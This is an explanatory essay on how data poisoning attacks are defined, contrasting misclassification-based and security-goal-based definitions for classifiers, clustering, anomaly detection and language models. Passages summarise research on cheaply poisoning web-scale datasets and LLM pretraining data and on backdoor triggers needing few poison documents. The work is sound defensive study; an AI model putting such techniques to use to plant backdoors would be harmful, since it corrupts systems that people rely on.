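# Why definitions of poisoning attacks built around misclassification fail to cover unsupervised learning

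## Poisoning, labels and learning without labels

A poisoning attack is deliberate tampering with the data from which a machine-learning system learns. To build a spam filter, for example, an engineer gives several thousand emails to an algorithm, which uses them to derive rules for recognising spam. Anyone who can add emails to that set has some influence over the rules. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first known attack of this kind to 2006, when researchers fed misleading network traffic to a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Since then researchers have poisoned spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers and language models.

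Under the usual definition of poisoning, an attacker tampers with the data so that the finished system misclassifies inputs. This definition only applies where there are classes, correct answers, and a later stage at which the system receives new inputs. Plenty of machine learning lacks at least one of these.

### Learning from labelled examples

In supervised learning, each training example comes with a label, the answer the system should give. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues describe the standard case in computer security in *The security of machine learning* (2010). The training data consists of pairs (x, y), where x is, say, an email and y is 1 if the email is malicious and 0 if it is harmless. The algorithm searches a family of functions for the one, f, whose outputs f(x) differ least from the labels y, usually with a penalty for complexity. A function that assigns inputs to classes is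 called a classifier.

A good fit to the training data is weak evidence that a classifier will do well on new mail, since it may have picked up accidents of the emails it learned from. Engineers therefore keep back a second set of labelled examples, the test data, and run the finished classifier on those. The test error is the share it gets wrong:

test error = (number of test samples where f(x) ≠ y) / (number of test samples)

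The filter can make two kinds of mistakes. A false positive is a harmless email that it marks as spam, and a false negative is spam that reaches the inbox.

This arrangement depends on two assumptions. The first is that someone can supply the correct labels, whether by sorting emails by hand or by running a suspicious program on a spare machine to see what it does. The second is that the data the system processes later will resemble the data it learned from, which Barreno and colleagues call stationarity. An attacker who can influence either dataset can easily break the second assumption.

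### Learning without labels

An unsupervised learning algorithm receives only the samples, without the labels y, and looks for structure in them. The tasks that matter most for defining poisoning are clustering, anomaly detection, feature learning, and data generation.

Clustering groups similar samples together without being told in advance which sample belongs where. *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (Biggio, Pillai and colleagues, 2013) describes a clustering algorithm as a function that takes an entire dataset D and returns a grouping C = f(D), whereas a classifier takes one email at a time. *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* (Biggio, Rieck and colleagues, 2014) explains why clustering is useful in malware analysis. Malware writers can produce large numbers of disguised variants of one program, but the variants tend to behave similarly once they run. Analysts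 therefore run each sample in a monitored environment, record its behaviour and cluster the records. The resulting families help them recognise variants of known malware and spot new families.

Anomaly detection means learning what normal data looks like and flagging the rest. A simple detector computes the centre of its training data, draws a sphere around it, and flags anything outside. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) studied a more elaborate detector in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. It monitored traffic volume on the links of Abilene, a backbone network, with 54 measurements for each time window. It used principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which data varies most, and flagged traffic that departed too far from that pattern. Its training data had no labels, but it marked new traffic as normal or anomalous, so in use it looked much like a classifier.

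Other systems learn a useful description of their data, or learn to produce more data like it. *Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning* (Mohus and Li, 2023) reviews 86 papers and describes the main designs. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. Most autoencoders force the data through a narrow middle layer, so the network has to find a compact description, which other programs can then use as a set of features. A generative adversarial network trains two networks against each other. One turns random noise into samples, and the other tries to tell those samples from the training data. Mohus and Li found poisoning attacks against most types of unsupervised learning.

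This argument needs qualifying for large language models. In pretraining, the first and longest phase of their training, they learn by predicting pieces of text from the surrounding text. Vassilev and colleagues class this as self-supervised learning, in which the correct answers come from the data itself and not from human labellers. Each prediction can therefore be scored against an answer, but that answer is whatever text appears in the data. If an attacker wrote the text, the model is scored as correct when it predicts the attacker's words.

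### Poisoning and evasion

Poisoning happens before or during learning, whereas evasion happens afterwards. In evasion, the attacker alters an input so that the finished model mishandles it, without changing the model itself. A spammer who misspells telltale words or pads an advertisement with innocent ones is evading the filter.

Barreno and colleagues give an example of poisoning. A spammer plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" Some weeks earlier, the spammer sends harmless mail that reads "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two messages look identical to a filter that only checks which words appear. If the filter retrains on the harmless one, it learns to let the pitch through. The scheme fails if the retraining comes too late, or if the pitch contains words so typical of spam that a few harmless messages cannot offset them.

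Some attacks involve both training and test time. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern, called the trigger, in the training data, and the model learns a response that appears only when a later input contains the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues count this as poisoning, and note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both training and test data. They also use the term "model poisoning" for direct tampering with a model's parameters, which need not involve the training data.

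The distinction between poisoning and evasion is hard to apply to clustering. There is no finished model to evade, because the samples the attacker alters are among those the algorithm groups. Biggio, Pillai and colleagues conclude that an attacker can change a clustering only by influencing its input data.

### What attackers are after

Security researchers also sort attacks by the property of the system that the attacker violates. In an integrity violation, the attacker, like the watch seller, gets something past a system that otherwise works normally. In one real case, Vassilev and colleagues report, attackers sent millions of emails around 2016 to try to mistrain Gmail's spam filter so that their later malicious mail would go unnoticed.

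In an availability violation, the attacker makes the system's output useless to its legitimate users. Huang and colleagues describe a "dictionary attack" on SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter. The attacker sends emails containing a huge vocabulary of ordinary words, up to 90,000 in one version. When the recipient marks these emails as spam, the filter comes to associate the whole vocabulary with spam and starts sending legitimate mail to the junk folder. A user who loses enough real mail will probably switch the filter off, which lets ordinary spam through.

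A privacy violation extracts information about the system's users. For instance, an attacker might send chosen messages to a company's spam filter and use its responses to infer what the private mail in its training data contained. Barreno and colleagues had used only integrity and availability, tying integrity to false negatives and availability mostly to false positives. Huang and colleagues added privacy and widened availability to cover any errors numerous enough to make the system unusable.

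Attacks also differ in breadth. A targeted attack aims at chosen samples, while an indiscriminate attack aims at any sample. The dictionary attack is indiscriminate because blocking any legitimate email serves its purpose. The focused attack is targeted and aims to block one particular message, such as a rival firm's reply to a customer. The attacker guesses some of the message's words and sends spam full of them. Huang and colleagues simulated 200 focused attacks on an inbox of 5,000 emails, with an attacker who guessed each word of the target correctly half the time. They found the attacks highly effective even when attack emails made up a small percentage of the training data. Breadth is independent of the property violated, and it is a matter of degree. The watch seller's attack is targeted if it has to work for one particular pitch, and closer to indiscriminate if it can work for any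 of a hundred variants.

### How unlabelled data reaches the algorithm

Labels make attacks harder but don't prevent them. Huang and colleagues attacked one system that learned from labels and one that didn't. The first, SpamBayes, learns from mail that its own users have sorted. It is hard to trick people into marking spam as good mail, so the researchers judged integrity attacks that relied on such mistakes unrealistic and designed messages that users would willingly mark as spam. The second, a traffic detector, used no labels, so the attacker didn't have to trick anyone into mislabeling data. This gave the attacker "a broad ability to manipulate data" and made both integrity and availability attacks feasible. The attacker still faced physical limits, such as the capacity of the network's links, and in the researchers' model could add traffic but not delay or delete anyone else's.

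Malware researchers often collect samples through honeypots, machines deliberately left vulnerable to attract attackers. *Measuring and Clustering Network Attackers using Medium-Interaction Honeypots* (Shamsi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes placing honeypots for five network protocols on the public internet, then clustering the recorded attacks to find addresses that a single operator probably controlled. Honeypots are useful because attackers supply the data, but this also lets attackers choose what goes into the dataset. Public scanning services create a similar opportunity because, as Biggio, Rieck and colleagues point out, anyone can submit samples to VirusTotal or Anubis, and researchers use these services as sources of malware. An attacker who submits enough files controls a small percentage of the data researchers cluster next. The attacker is constrained here too, because a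 malware sample that must still work can only be changed so much.

The open web is the largest source of unlabelled data and the hardest to inspect. The unlabelled part of a dataset may consist of whatever strangers have uploaded. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) cites an image classifier whose makers scraped a billion pictures from Instagram. Its attack targets systems that learn from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, and in many settings it succeeded with only 0.1% of the unlabelled data poisoned. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) argues that manual review would remove the whole advantage of training on uncurated data, although automatic filters might still catch some of the poison.

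Poisoning a web dataset can be cheap. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied image datasets published as lists of web addresses, from which each user downloads the pictures. Anyone who buys an expired domain on such a list controls what later users download from it. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large sets of captioned images. They also showed that an attacker can predict, to the minute, when the makers of Wikipedia's official snapshots will copy a given article. A malicious edit made just before then stays in the snapshot even if a moderator reverts it minutes later. At the time, they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset.

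Developers of language models do filter their data, so a planted text may never reach the model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how many would. They simulated an attacker who posts comments under web pages, and multiplied the chances of passing each stage:

- 3.4% of the 181,857 pages they scanned from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, had comment sections.
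- 71.9% of the planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text.
- 5.5% of the pages carrying those comments survived the filters for form, language and quality.

The product is about 0.13% of pages, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in a modern training corpus (0.067%). The filters removed most pages, but pages with ordinary comments survived only slightly more often, at 7.2%, because the filters select for quality and do little to detect malice. Planting text through automated advertising failed because the text never appeared in the extracted page.

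How much damage an attacker could do at a survival rate of 0.13% depends on how many malicious documents a backdoor needs. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that this number barely changed with the size of the dataset. Graf and colleagues use 250 documents as their working figure, based on that study. At their estimated survival rate, an attacker would have to try around 190,000 pages, which they consider feasible with automated commenting.

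### The question of definition

Researchers can agree that poisoning involves tampering with the data a system learns from. Much of the data open to tampering feeds systems with no labels, and sometimes with no test phase either, so it is an open question what else the term should require. Researchers use three definitions. Under the error-based definition, poisoning is tampering with training data to cause misclassification at test time, either overall or on chosen inputs. The goal-based definition identifies poisoning by the security property it violates, with a measure of damage suited to each kind of learning. Under the control-based definition, poisoning is any malicious use of control over training data, whatever the attacker's goal.

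## The case for defining poisoning by classification error

The error-based definition comes from research on support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes with a boundary placed to leave as wide a gap as possible between them. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) showed that an attacker could badly misplace this boundary by adding a single training example. Their attack aimed to cause more errors at test time, and this goal later became the usual definition of poisoning.

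### From an attack to a definition

The attacker in the 2012 paper wants to find the one labelled point that lowers the classifier's accuracy most. The attacker first copies a training example from one class and gives it the label of the other. The attacker then retrains the classifier with this point included, measures how badly it does on a separate set of correctly labelled examples, and moves the point slightly in the direction that makes the result worse. These steps are repeated until the gains become negligible.

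Biggio and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with classifiers that told 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0. Each classifier learned from 100 images. In the runs they show, one attack point raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, much more than flipping the label alone did. The finished attack points looked like hybrids of two digits, such as a 7 whose bottom had straightened to resemble a 1. The attacker in these experiments knew the training data and chose the attack point's label. The researchers conceded that choosing the label may be unrealistic where trusted people do the labelling, as when users sort their own mail.

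This attack aimed to cause more errors, but the researchers defined poisoning more broadly, as injecting specially crafted points into the training data. By their account, earlier studies of poisoning had covered only simple anomaly detectors, so the term was already used outside ordinary classification.

Over the next five years, causing misclassification went from being the aim of particular poisoning attacks to being part of the definition of poisoning. In a 2014 follow-up, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, making the classifier misclassify as many test samples as possible was still the goal of one attack on one type of classifier. In *Wild Patterns*, a review of ten years of research, Biggio and Roli (2017) wrote that poisoning attacks in general "aim to increase the number of misclassified samples at test time". They also defined integrity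 violations as misclassifications that leave the system's normal operation intact, and availability violations as misclassifications that disrupt it. Their framework covered only supervised learning, and they referred readers elsewhere for attacks on clustering, but later users of the wording did not always keep to that limit.

### Three kinds of misclassification

The sequel is a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, describe poisoning as manipulating the training data to degrade the model's performance at test time. They divide it into three classes and define each by what the model misclassifies:

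- In indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker tries to maximise the classification error on clean test samples.
- In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to misclassify a specific set of clean test samples.
- In backdoor poisoning, the attacker wants the model to assign any input that contains the trigger to a class of the attacker's choice.

The running example is a street-sign classifier. An indiscriminate attack shifts the decision boundary so that the model classifies many stop signs as speed limit signs. A targeted attack causes this error for one particular stop sign. A backdoor attack causes it only for stop signs that carry the trigger.

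The survey also sorts attacks by "error specificity", a term from *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017). A classifier with two classes can give only one wrong answer for each input, but a classifier of the ten digits can give nine. An attacker may want a 7 classified as a 1 in particular, which Muñoz-González and colleagues call error-specific, or as anything except a 7, which they call error-generic. An error-generic attack succeeds when the model picks any class other than the true one, so the term has no meaning for data without true classes.

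Cinà and colleagues categorise around 45 attacks and more than 70 defences, all from computer vision and mostly aimed at image classifiers. They include clustering and anomaly detection in a one-paragraph list of other areas, alongside regression, reinforcement learning, spam filtering and several more. Citing lack of space, they give references there without describing the attacks. They count attacks on clustering as poisoning, although their three classes have no obvious place for them.

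Even for classifiers, the definition leaves out "sponge" poisoning, in which the attacker slows the model's predictions. A sponge-poisoned model can be too slow to use even if all its predictions are correct. Cinà and colleagues discuss the attack under indiscriminate poisoning, but note that it harms availability by means other than classification error.

Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned offensive remarks from Twitter users, is another awkward case for this definition. Both surveys cite it as poisoning in practice, and Biggio and Roli add that Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours. Tay wrote messages rather than assigning classes, so its remarks are hard to describe as misclassifications.

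### The two-level optimisation problem

The 2012 attack has a structure that researchers have since reused for most optimised poisoning attacks. On the lower level, the victim trains a model in the ordinary way, by minimising its loss (a measure of how far its outputs are from the desired ones) on the training data. On the upper level, the attacker chooses attack points so that this training produces a bad model. In slightly simplified notation, Cinà and colleagues write the attacker's problem as:

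maximise L(V, M, θ\*) over all δ in Δ

subject to: θ\* minimises L_train(D ∪ D_p(δ), M, θ)

| Symbol | Meaning | Labels? |
|---|---|---|
| D | The clean training data | Yes, one for each sample |
| D_p(δ) | The attack points, after the attacker has changed them by δ | Yes, either chosen by the attacker or left as they were |
| Δ | The changes open to the attacker, such as those too small to notice | No |
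| M | The model, for example a support vector machine | No |
| θ, θ\* | The model's adjustable parameters, and their values after training | Only through the data |
| L_train | The victim's training loss | Yes, it compares predictions with the labels in D and D_p |
| V | Clean validation data, kept out of training | Yes, the correct ones |
| L | The loss on V, which the attacker wants to raise | Yes, it compares predictions with the correct labels |

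In the 2012 attack, L was the hinge loss:

L = sum over V of max(0, 1 − y·f(x))

Here f(x) is the classifier's score for x, and its sign gives the predicted class. The correct label y is either +1 or −1. A validation example with y = +1 and a score of +2 adds nothing to the hinge loss. If the attack pushes the score down to −0.5, the classifier gets the example wrong, and the example adds 1.5 to the loss. The attack uses the hinge loss in place of the error rate because the error rate changes in jumps, so it gives the search no slope to follow.

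The definition requires labels only for V. The lower level can work without labels, as it does when the victim trains an autoencoder, but the upper level measures the attacker's success with a classification loss, which needs a correct label for every sample in V. The loss also requires V itself, a set of samples outside the training data to which someone can apply the finished model.

The two-level structure does not require classification. Biggio and Roli start from a more general problem, in which the attacker maximises some measure of the attack's effectiveness, and they note that researchers have used the same formulation against clustering. Using a classification loss as that measure gives the error-based definition. Someone studying another type of learning could use a different measure and keep the rest of the formulation.

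The problem takes a lot of computation to solve, because every change to an attack point changes the trained model. The older methods calculate this effect from equations that hold once training has finished, which requires inverting a matrix. The computation needed for the inversion grows with the cube of the number of parameters, so these methods can't be used on modern neural networks. Muñoz-González and colleagues avoided the inversion by tracing the steps of training backwards, which let them attack neural networks directly. In 2022, Cinà and colleagues still considered it unclear whether indiscriminate attacks could seriously damage deep networks under realistic conditions. Several of the attacks they reviewed assumed that the attacker controlled nearly the whole training set.

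### The narrow form and the wide form

The error-based definition has a narrow form, in which the attacker wants to raise the model's overall error, and a wide form, in which the attacker wants to cause some chosen misclassification, even of a single input. Many objections to the definition apply only to the narrow form.

The difference shows up in the mathematics. Cinà and colleagues combine their three classes in one objective, in which the attacker maximises

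α·L(V) − β·L(V_t)

where V_t contains the samples the attacker cares about, with the trigger added if the attack is a backdoor. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the narrow form. To get a targeted or backdoor attack, let V_t carry the labels that the attacker wants and set α = −1 and β = 1. The attacker then pushes the chosen samples towards the chosen labels while keeping the loss on everything else low. A good backdoor attacker is therefore trying to preserve the accuracy that the narrow form says poisoners want to destroy.

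Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared the two aims under the same conditions. They trained three standard classifiers on 8,000 images and tested them on 2,000, using MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing pictures, Fashion-MNIST. In one attack they gave 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images a random wrong label. In the other they stamped a white square of 3 × 3 pixels in the corner of the same share of images and labelled those images as class 0. For MNIST at the 20% rate, they found:

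| Classifier | Accuracy without poisoning | Accuracy with flipped labels | Accuracy with backdoor | Images with the trigger assigned to class 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.05% | 83.00% | 89.80% | 98.84% |
| Linear support vector machine | 84.00% | 79.05% | 82.85% | 99.56% |
| Random forest | 94.75% | 94.00% | 94.25% | 100% |

Flipped labels lowered logistic regression's accuracy by about seven percentage points, which anyone who tested the model would notice, while the backdoor lowered it by only a quarter of a point. At the 5% poisoning rate, the random forest with a backdoor classified one more clean test image correctly than the unpoisoned model did, so its overall error did not reveal the attack, yet it assigned every image with the trigger to class 0. The experiment was small and used one fixed random seed, and some of the differences are probably noise. On Fashion-MNIST,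 for instance, the support vector machine did slightly worse with 10% of labels flipped than with 20%. But the backdoor succeeded at least 96.67% of the time in all 18 combinations of dataset, classifier and poisoning rate, which is far too consistent to be chance.

The wide form covers these backdoors, since a 7 with a white square is still a 7 and the model classifies it as a 0. It also covers the watch seller from the previous section, who needs the filter to misjudge one advertisement. It even covers the "robustness attacks" described in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). These attacks don't reduce accuracy on clean samples, but they make the model easier to fool later with slightly altered inputs, so the eventual harm is still a misclassification.

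Zhao and colleagues also describe attacks on fairness, including a backdoor that makes a model treat demographic groups more unequally without lowering its overall accuracy. The wide form can probably cover this if the attacker does it by causing particular people to be misclassified. It fits less well, though, because the attacker wants to widen the gap between groups and may not care which individual decisions are wrong.

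### Why researchers use it

The best argument for the error-based definition is that error can be measured. The error rate is a single number that anyone with a labelled test set can compute. It means the same thing for a spam filter as for a digit classifier, and it doesn't depend on how the attacker made the attack points. It also gives researchers a quantity to maximise and defenders a quantity to check, which a definition that required only "malicious" tampering would not.

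Measuring poisoning by classification error makes it possible to compare attacks, defences and models. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against the strength of the attack, such as the number of attack points. In their hypothetical example, the classifier that is more accurate on clean data becomes the less accurate of the two as the attack gets stronger, so a test without an attack would favour the wrong one. Such comparisons depend on keeping everything else equal. Cinà and colleagues cite a benchmark study which found that the success of many poisoning attacks depends heavily on the experimental setting, so error rates from different papers may be of little use for judging which attack is stronger.

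The error rate also tracks harm reasonably well where a classifier's output leads directly to a decision. More mistakes mean that people lose mail or read more advertisements, in the case of a spam filter, or that infected files get through, in the case of a malware detector. The measure is crude even here, because it counts a lost job offer the same as one extra advertisement, but engineers can weight the two types of error differently and still define poisoning by classification error.

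Finally, classification is well suited to formal guarantees. One family of defences in the survey splits the training data into many small subsets, trains a classifier on each, and has the classifiers vote. Suppose there are 100 classifiers trained on subsets that don't overlap, and 70 vote "stop sign" while 30 vote "speed limit". Each attack point lands in one subset, so it can change at most one vote. An attacker who adds 19 points can bring the result to 51 against 49 at best, so "stop sign" still wins no matter which points the attacker chooses.

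The guarantee is a weaker argument for the error-based definition than it first appears, because the vote count proves that the answer stays the same whether or not it was right. Correct labels are needed only to measure what share of the answers are both guaranteed and correct. A guarantee of stability might therefore be possible for systems whose outputs have no correct answer, provided there is some way to decide when two outputs count as the same.

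A more serious difficulty is that most of these advantages belong to the narrow form, which has one number that any defender can check but misses backdoors. The wide form includes backdoors, but it has no such number because each attacker has a different list of inputs and a different idea of what the model should do with them. Khan and Abusaqer needed a second number for their backdoors, the share of images with the trigger that the model assigned to class 0. They could compute it because they had designed the trigger, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't.

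### The wording in unsupervised research

In *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning*, Qiu (2022) defines poisoning broadly as polluting a model's training data, and gives its goal as maximising the model's error on new data. Qiu states the assumption behind this goal, that every sample could in principle have a correct label, and leaves unsupervised models out of the survey.

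Nkashama, Soltani and colleagues (2022) use almost the same wording as *Wild Patterns* for systems that learn without labels. In *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems*, they study six anomaly detectors that look for attacks on computer networks. They write that poisoning attacks "aim to increase the classification errors at test time", and that the attacker may want errors in general or errors in a specific class. This definition works in their experiments because the benchmark datasets record which traffic was malicious, so they could measure the detectors' errors. They also used some of these labels to set the threshold above which a detector raises an alarm. A company that uses unsupervised detection because it has no labelled traffic could not measure errors or set the threshold this way.

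## The case for defining poisoning by the security goal it violates

A company without labelled traffic cannot count its detector's errors, but it can still say what the detector is for. A goal-based definition of poisoning starts from that purpose by specifying what the attacker takes away from the people who rely on the system, and then measures the loss in a way that suits the type of learning. Biggio, Pillai and colleagues worked out such a definition for clustering in 2013.

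### Goals first, errors second

The security goals come from an earlier taxonomy in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006). The paper uses the example of an intrusion detection system, which classifies network events as normal or as intrusions. It distinguishes causative attacks, which alter training through the training data, from exploratory attacks, which probe the trained system. It also grades attacks by breadth, from targeted to indiscriminate, and separates two security violations. In an integrity attack, the system classifies intrusions as normal, producing false negatives. In an availability attack, it makes so many errors, both false negatives and false positives, that it becomes effectively unusable. Huang and colleagues returned to this wording when they widened availability in 2011.

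In their 2010 paper, Barreno and colleagues define the defender's goals before relating them to errors. The defender wants to keep attackers from reaching the system's assets and from interfering with normal operation. A false negative violates the first goal because a virus that slips through the filter can do damage. False positives tend to violate the second because a filter that blocks harmless files is itself interfering with normal operation. The researchers considered only two classes and remarked that extending the analysis of errors to more is not straightforward. The link between goals and errors was therefore already strained for a classifier of ten digits, even before anyone applied it to data with no classes.

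*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; online by 2013) describes the security goals in terms of access. An integrity violation gives the attacker access to whatever the classifier protects. An availability violation denies access to legitimate users, and a privacy violation lets the attacker obtain confidential information. Misclassification is secondary to these goals, as the way a classifier fails to meet them.

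This order is the main strength of the goal-based definition, because different types of learning can have the same goals but fail in different ways. The definition also helps with sponge poisoning and Tay, which the error-based definition handles badly. In both cases, users lose a working system, whether or not it misclassifies anything.

### Why the errors do not carry over

Biggio, Pillai and colleagues give two reasons why the supervised definitions don't work for clustering. One is that the samples generally aren't divided into a malicious class and a legitimate one, and a false negative requires both. In malware clustering, for instance, every sample is malicious, and the analyst wants to know which ones belong together.

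The word "generally" is needed because some attacks on clustering closely resemble misclassification. *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms* (Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra, 2019) mentions AnDarwin, a tool that sorts Android apps into plagiarised and non-plagiarised clusters. If someone disguises a plagiarised app so that it lands in the non-plagiarised cluster, the result is very close to an ordinary false negative.

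The other reason is that clustering has no test phase in which a finished model classifies new data, so the attacker has only causative influence. In a footnote, the researchers allow for an exploratory attack that only gathers information about the algorithm. The argument holds for algorithms that group one fixed dataset, but less well for neural networks that can assign new samples to clusters after training. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026), for example, tests such a model on inputs with and without a trigger.

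The usual formula measures the attacker's success on V, the clean validation data. Clustering has no correct labels to put in V, and no stage at which anyone would apply a finished model to V. Either reason alone would make the formula unusable for clustering.

The 2013 paper therefore restates each violation:

| Violation | Against a classifier | Against a clustering algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Malicious samples pass as legitimate, while the classification of legitimate samples stays the same | Chosen samples end up in a different group, while the rest of the clustering changes little |
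| Availability | The classifier makes as many errors as possible | The clustering becomes as bad as possible |
| Privacy | The attacker infers confidential information from the classifier's responses | The attacker learns about the system's users by working backwards from the clusters |

Restating the security goals for clustering makes integrity and availability violations harder to tell apart. In a two-class filter, false negatives and false positives are different kinds of error, but in a clustering, both violations consist of samples changing groups. They differ in how many samples move and whether the attacker chose them. The paper sets no threshold for how much the rest of the clustering may change before an integrity violation becomes an availability violation. It also gives no formula for privacy. Biggio and Roli's later chart of attacks by goal and capability leaves the box for privacy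 attacks through training data empty.

The distinction between targeted and indiscriminate attacks carries over to clustering more easily. A targeted attack changes the grouping of particular samples, and an indiscriminate attack may change the grouping of any sample. *Strong Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Unsupervised Machine Learning Models* (2019) uses "targeted" differently, for attacks that aim at a particular wrong class. Biggio and Roli call these attacks error-specific, and they do need classes. This difference in terms mostly explains why the paper describes targeted attacks as a poor fit for clustering, which has no true labels. Biggio and Roli had already warned that using "targeted" in both senses could cause confusion.

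### The attacker's problem

The framework describes an attacker by a goal, some knowledge of the system, and some capability to manipulate data. Put together, these give an optimisation problem. In slightly changed notation, the attacker wants to

maximise E[g(A′; κ)] over all A′ in Ω(A), with κ drawn from μ

A is the set of samples the attacker starts with, such as several pieces of malware. A′ is the set the attacker adds to the data, after any alterations. The goal function g scores each A′ by how well it serves the attacker's purpose.

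The score depends on κ, the facts about the system that the attacker may or may not know: the rest of the data, the features that describe each sample, the algorithm, and its settings. The probability distribution μ describes the attacker's uncertainty about κ, and E is the average score over μ. Suppose the attacker thinks the analyst is equally likely to ask for three clusters or five. One choice of A′ would score 10 with three clusters and 0 with five, while another would score 6 with either. The averages are 5 and 6, so the attacker should choose the second.

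Ω(A) is the set of manipulations available to the attacker. For malware, it might limit how many samples the attacker can add and how much the attacker can change each one. If the attack points don't need to do anything malicious themselves, A can be empty, in which case the attacker creates them from scratch.

This problem has no correct labels and no validation set. The learning takes place inside g, because scoring A′ requires running the algorithm on the data with A′ included.

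### Poisoning and obfuscation

Biggio, Pillai and colleagues work out two special cases in which the attacker knows everything about the system, so μ puts all its weight on the true κ and no averaging is needed. The assumption of full knowledge is unrealistic in most settings, but it gives the defender a worst case to plan for.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker wants to

maximise d(C, f_D(D ∪ A′)), with at most m attack points in A′

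Here D is the untampered data and C = f(D) is the reference clustering. The algorithm runs on D and the attack points together, and f_D restricts the resulting clustering to D. The distance d can be any suitable distance between two clusterings, such as one based on how many pairs of samples share a cluster in one clustering but not the other. The attack points must also lie within a fixed range of feature values, for example the smallest box that contains all the data.

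Biggio, Rieck and colleagues measure the impact only on D because the attacker wants to disrupt the grouping of other people's samples, and counting the attack points as well could distort the result.

In an obfuscation attack, the attacker has samples to hide, and wants to

minimise d(C_t, f(D ∪ A′)), where no sample in A moves further than d_max

C_t is the clustering the attacker wants. It leaves every sample in D where the reference clustering had it and puts the attacker's samples where the attacker wants them, such as in a well-known malware family. This time the distance includes the attacker's samples, since the purpose of the attack is to control their position. In the paper's test, the attacker altered images of the digit 3 until the algorithm grouped them with the 6s.

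Poisoning in this sense is an indiscriminate availability violation and obfuscation is a targeted integrity violation, which leaves out other combinations that the 2006 taxonomy allows, such as making a system unusable for one particular person. A malware writer might also want to scatter one existing family across several clusters, so that analysts stop seeing it as a family, while everything else looks normal. By the restated definition this is an integrity violation, but it isn't poisoning, because it is not indiscriminate, or obfuscation, because the obfuscation formula keeps the existing samples in their original groups. The general problem can still describe the attack, with a C_t in which that one family is scattered.

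Chhabra and colleagues found a similar gap with a real attack. Their attacker takes two neighbouring clusters, picks the sample in one that lies closest to the centre of the other, and shifts it slightly, without making it stand out as an outlier. This moves the boundary between the clusters, so other samples that the attacker did not alter switch clusters. The researchers call this spill-over. They write that neither the poisoning nor the obfuscation definition fits it, and that misclustering, unlike misclassification, has no settled meaning. They therefore define the attacker's goal as moving as many samples as possible into the chosen cluster.

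But they find the best shift by maximising the 2013 distance between the clusterings before and after the attack, changing only a sign in the notation. That makes spill-over closer to the 2013 version of poisoning than they suggest. The biggest difference is in Ω, since their attacker alters one existing sample instead of adding new ones.

### One word for two opposite goals

The 2013 paper reserves the word "poisoning" for availability violations, and the 2014 follow-up on malware explicitly defines poisoning attacks as indiscriminate availability violations. Kloft and Laskov had already used the word for an integrity attack in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010). They study a detector that learns what normal data looks like from unlabelled traffic and keeps updating. Their attacker adds crafted data until the detector accepts one particular malicious input, which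 they classify as a causative integrity attack in Barreno's taxonomy. This attacker needs the detector to keep working, unlike one who violates availability to ruin the system's output. Kloft and Laskov set aside attacks that flood the operator with false alarms, and in part of their analysis the attacker must keep false alarms below a limit.

The 2013 paper doesn't mention the conflict. It cites the conference version of Kloft and Laskov's work and the 2012 attack on support vector machines as examples of poisoning against supervised learning. The 2012 attack fits because it was designed to raise a classifier's overall error, but Kloft and Laskov's detector uses no labels, and their attacker aims to violate integrity. The paper also swaps its terms in one sentence, matching integrity with poisoning and availability with obfuscation, though the definitions that follow clearly pair them the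 other way.

Later authors did not adopt the restriction. Huang and colleagues used "poisoning" for their integrity attack on the Abilene traffic detector, and by 2017 Biggio and Roli, who had both worked on the 2013 paper, listed poisoning under integrity as well as availability. Mohus and Li put poisoning of autoencoders under integrity, but one aim they list for it, preventing a model's intended functionality, is also how they define an availability attack. They classify attempts to hide samples in existing clusters as evasion, even though the 2013 framework treats all manipulation of a clustering as causative.

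Limiting "poisoning" to attacks on availability has awkward results. It would exclude the watch seller who sends harmless mail to retrain a spam filter, as well as someone who plants a backdoor. It would also exclude obfuscation, even though the attacker tampers with data that shapes the result. In the 2013 test, some of the altered 3s seem to have pulled the remaining 3s into the cluster of 6s by acting as bridge points, which are attack points that lie between two clusters and cause the algorithm to join them. Bridge points are also the paper's main tool for poisoning.

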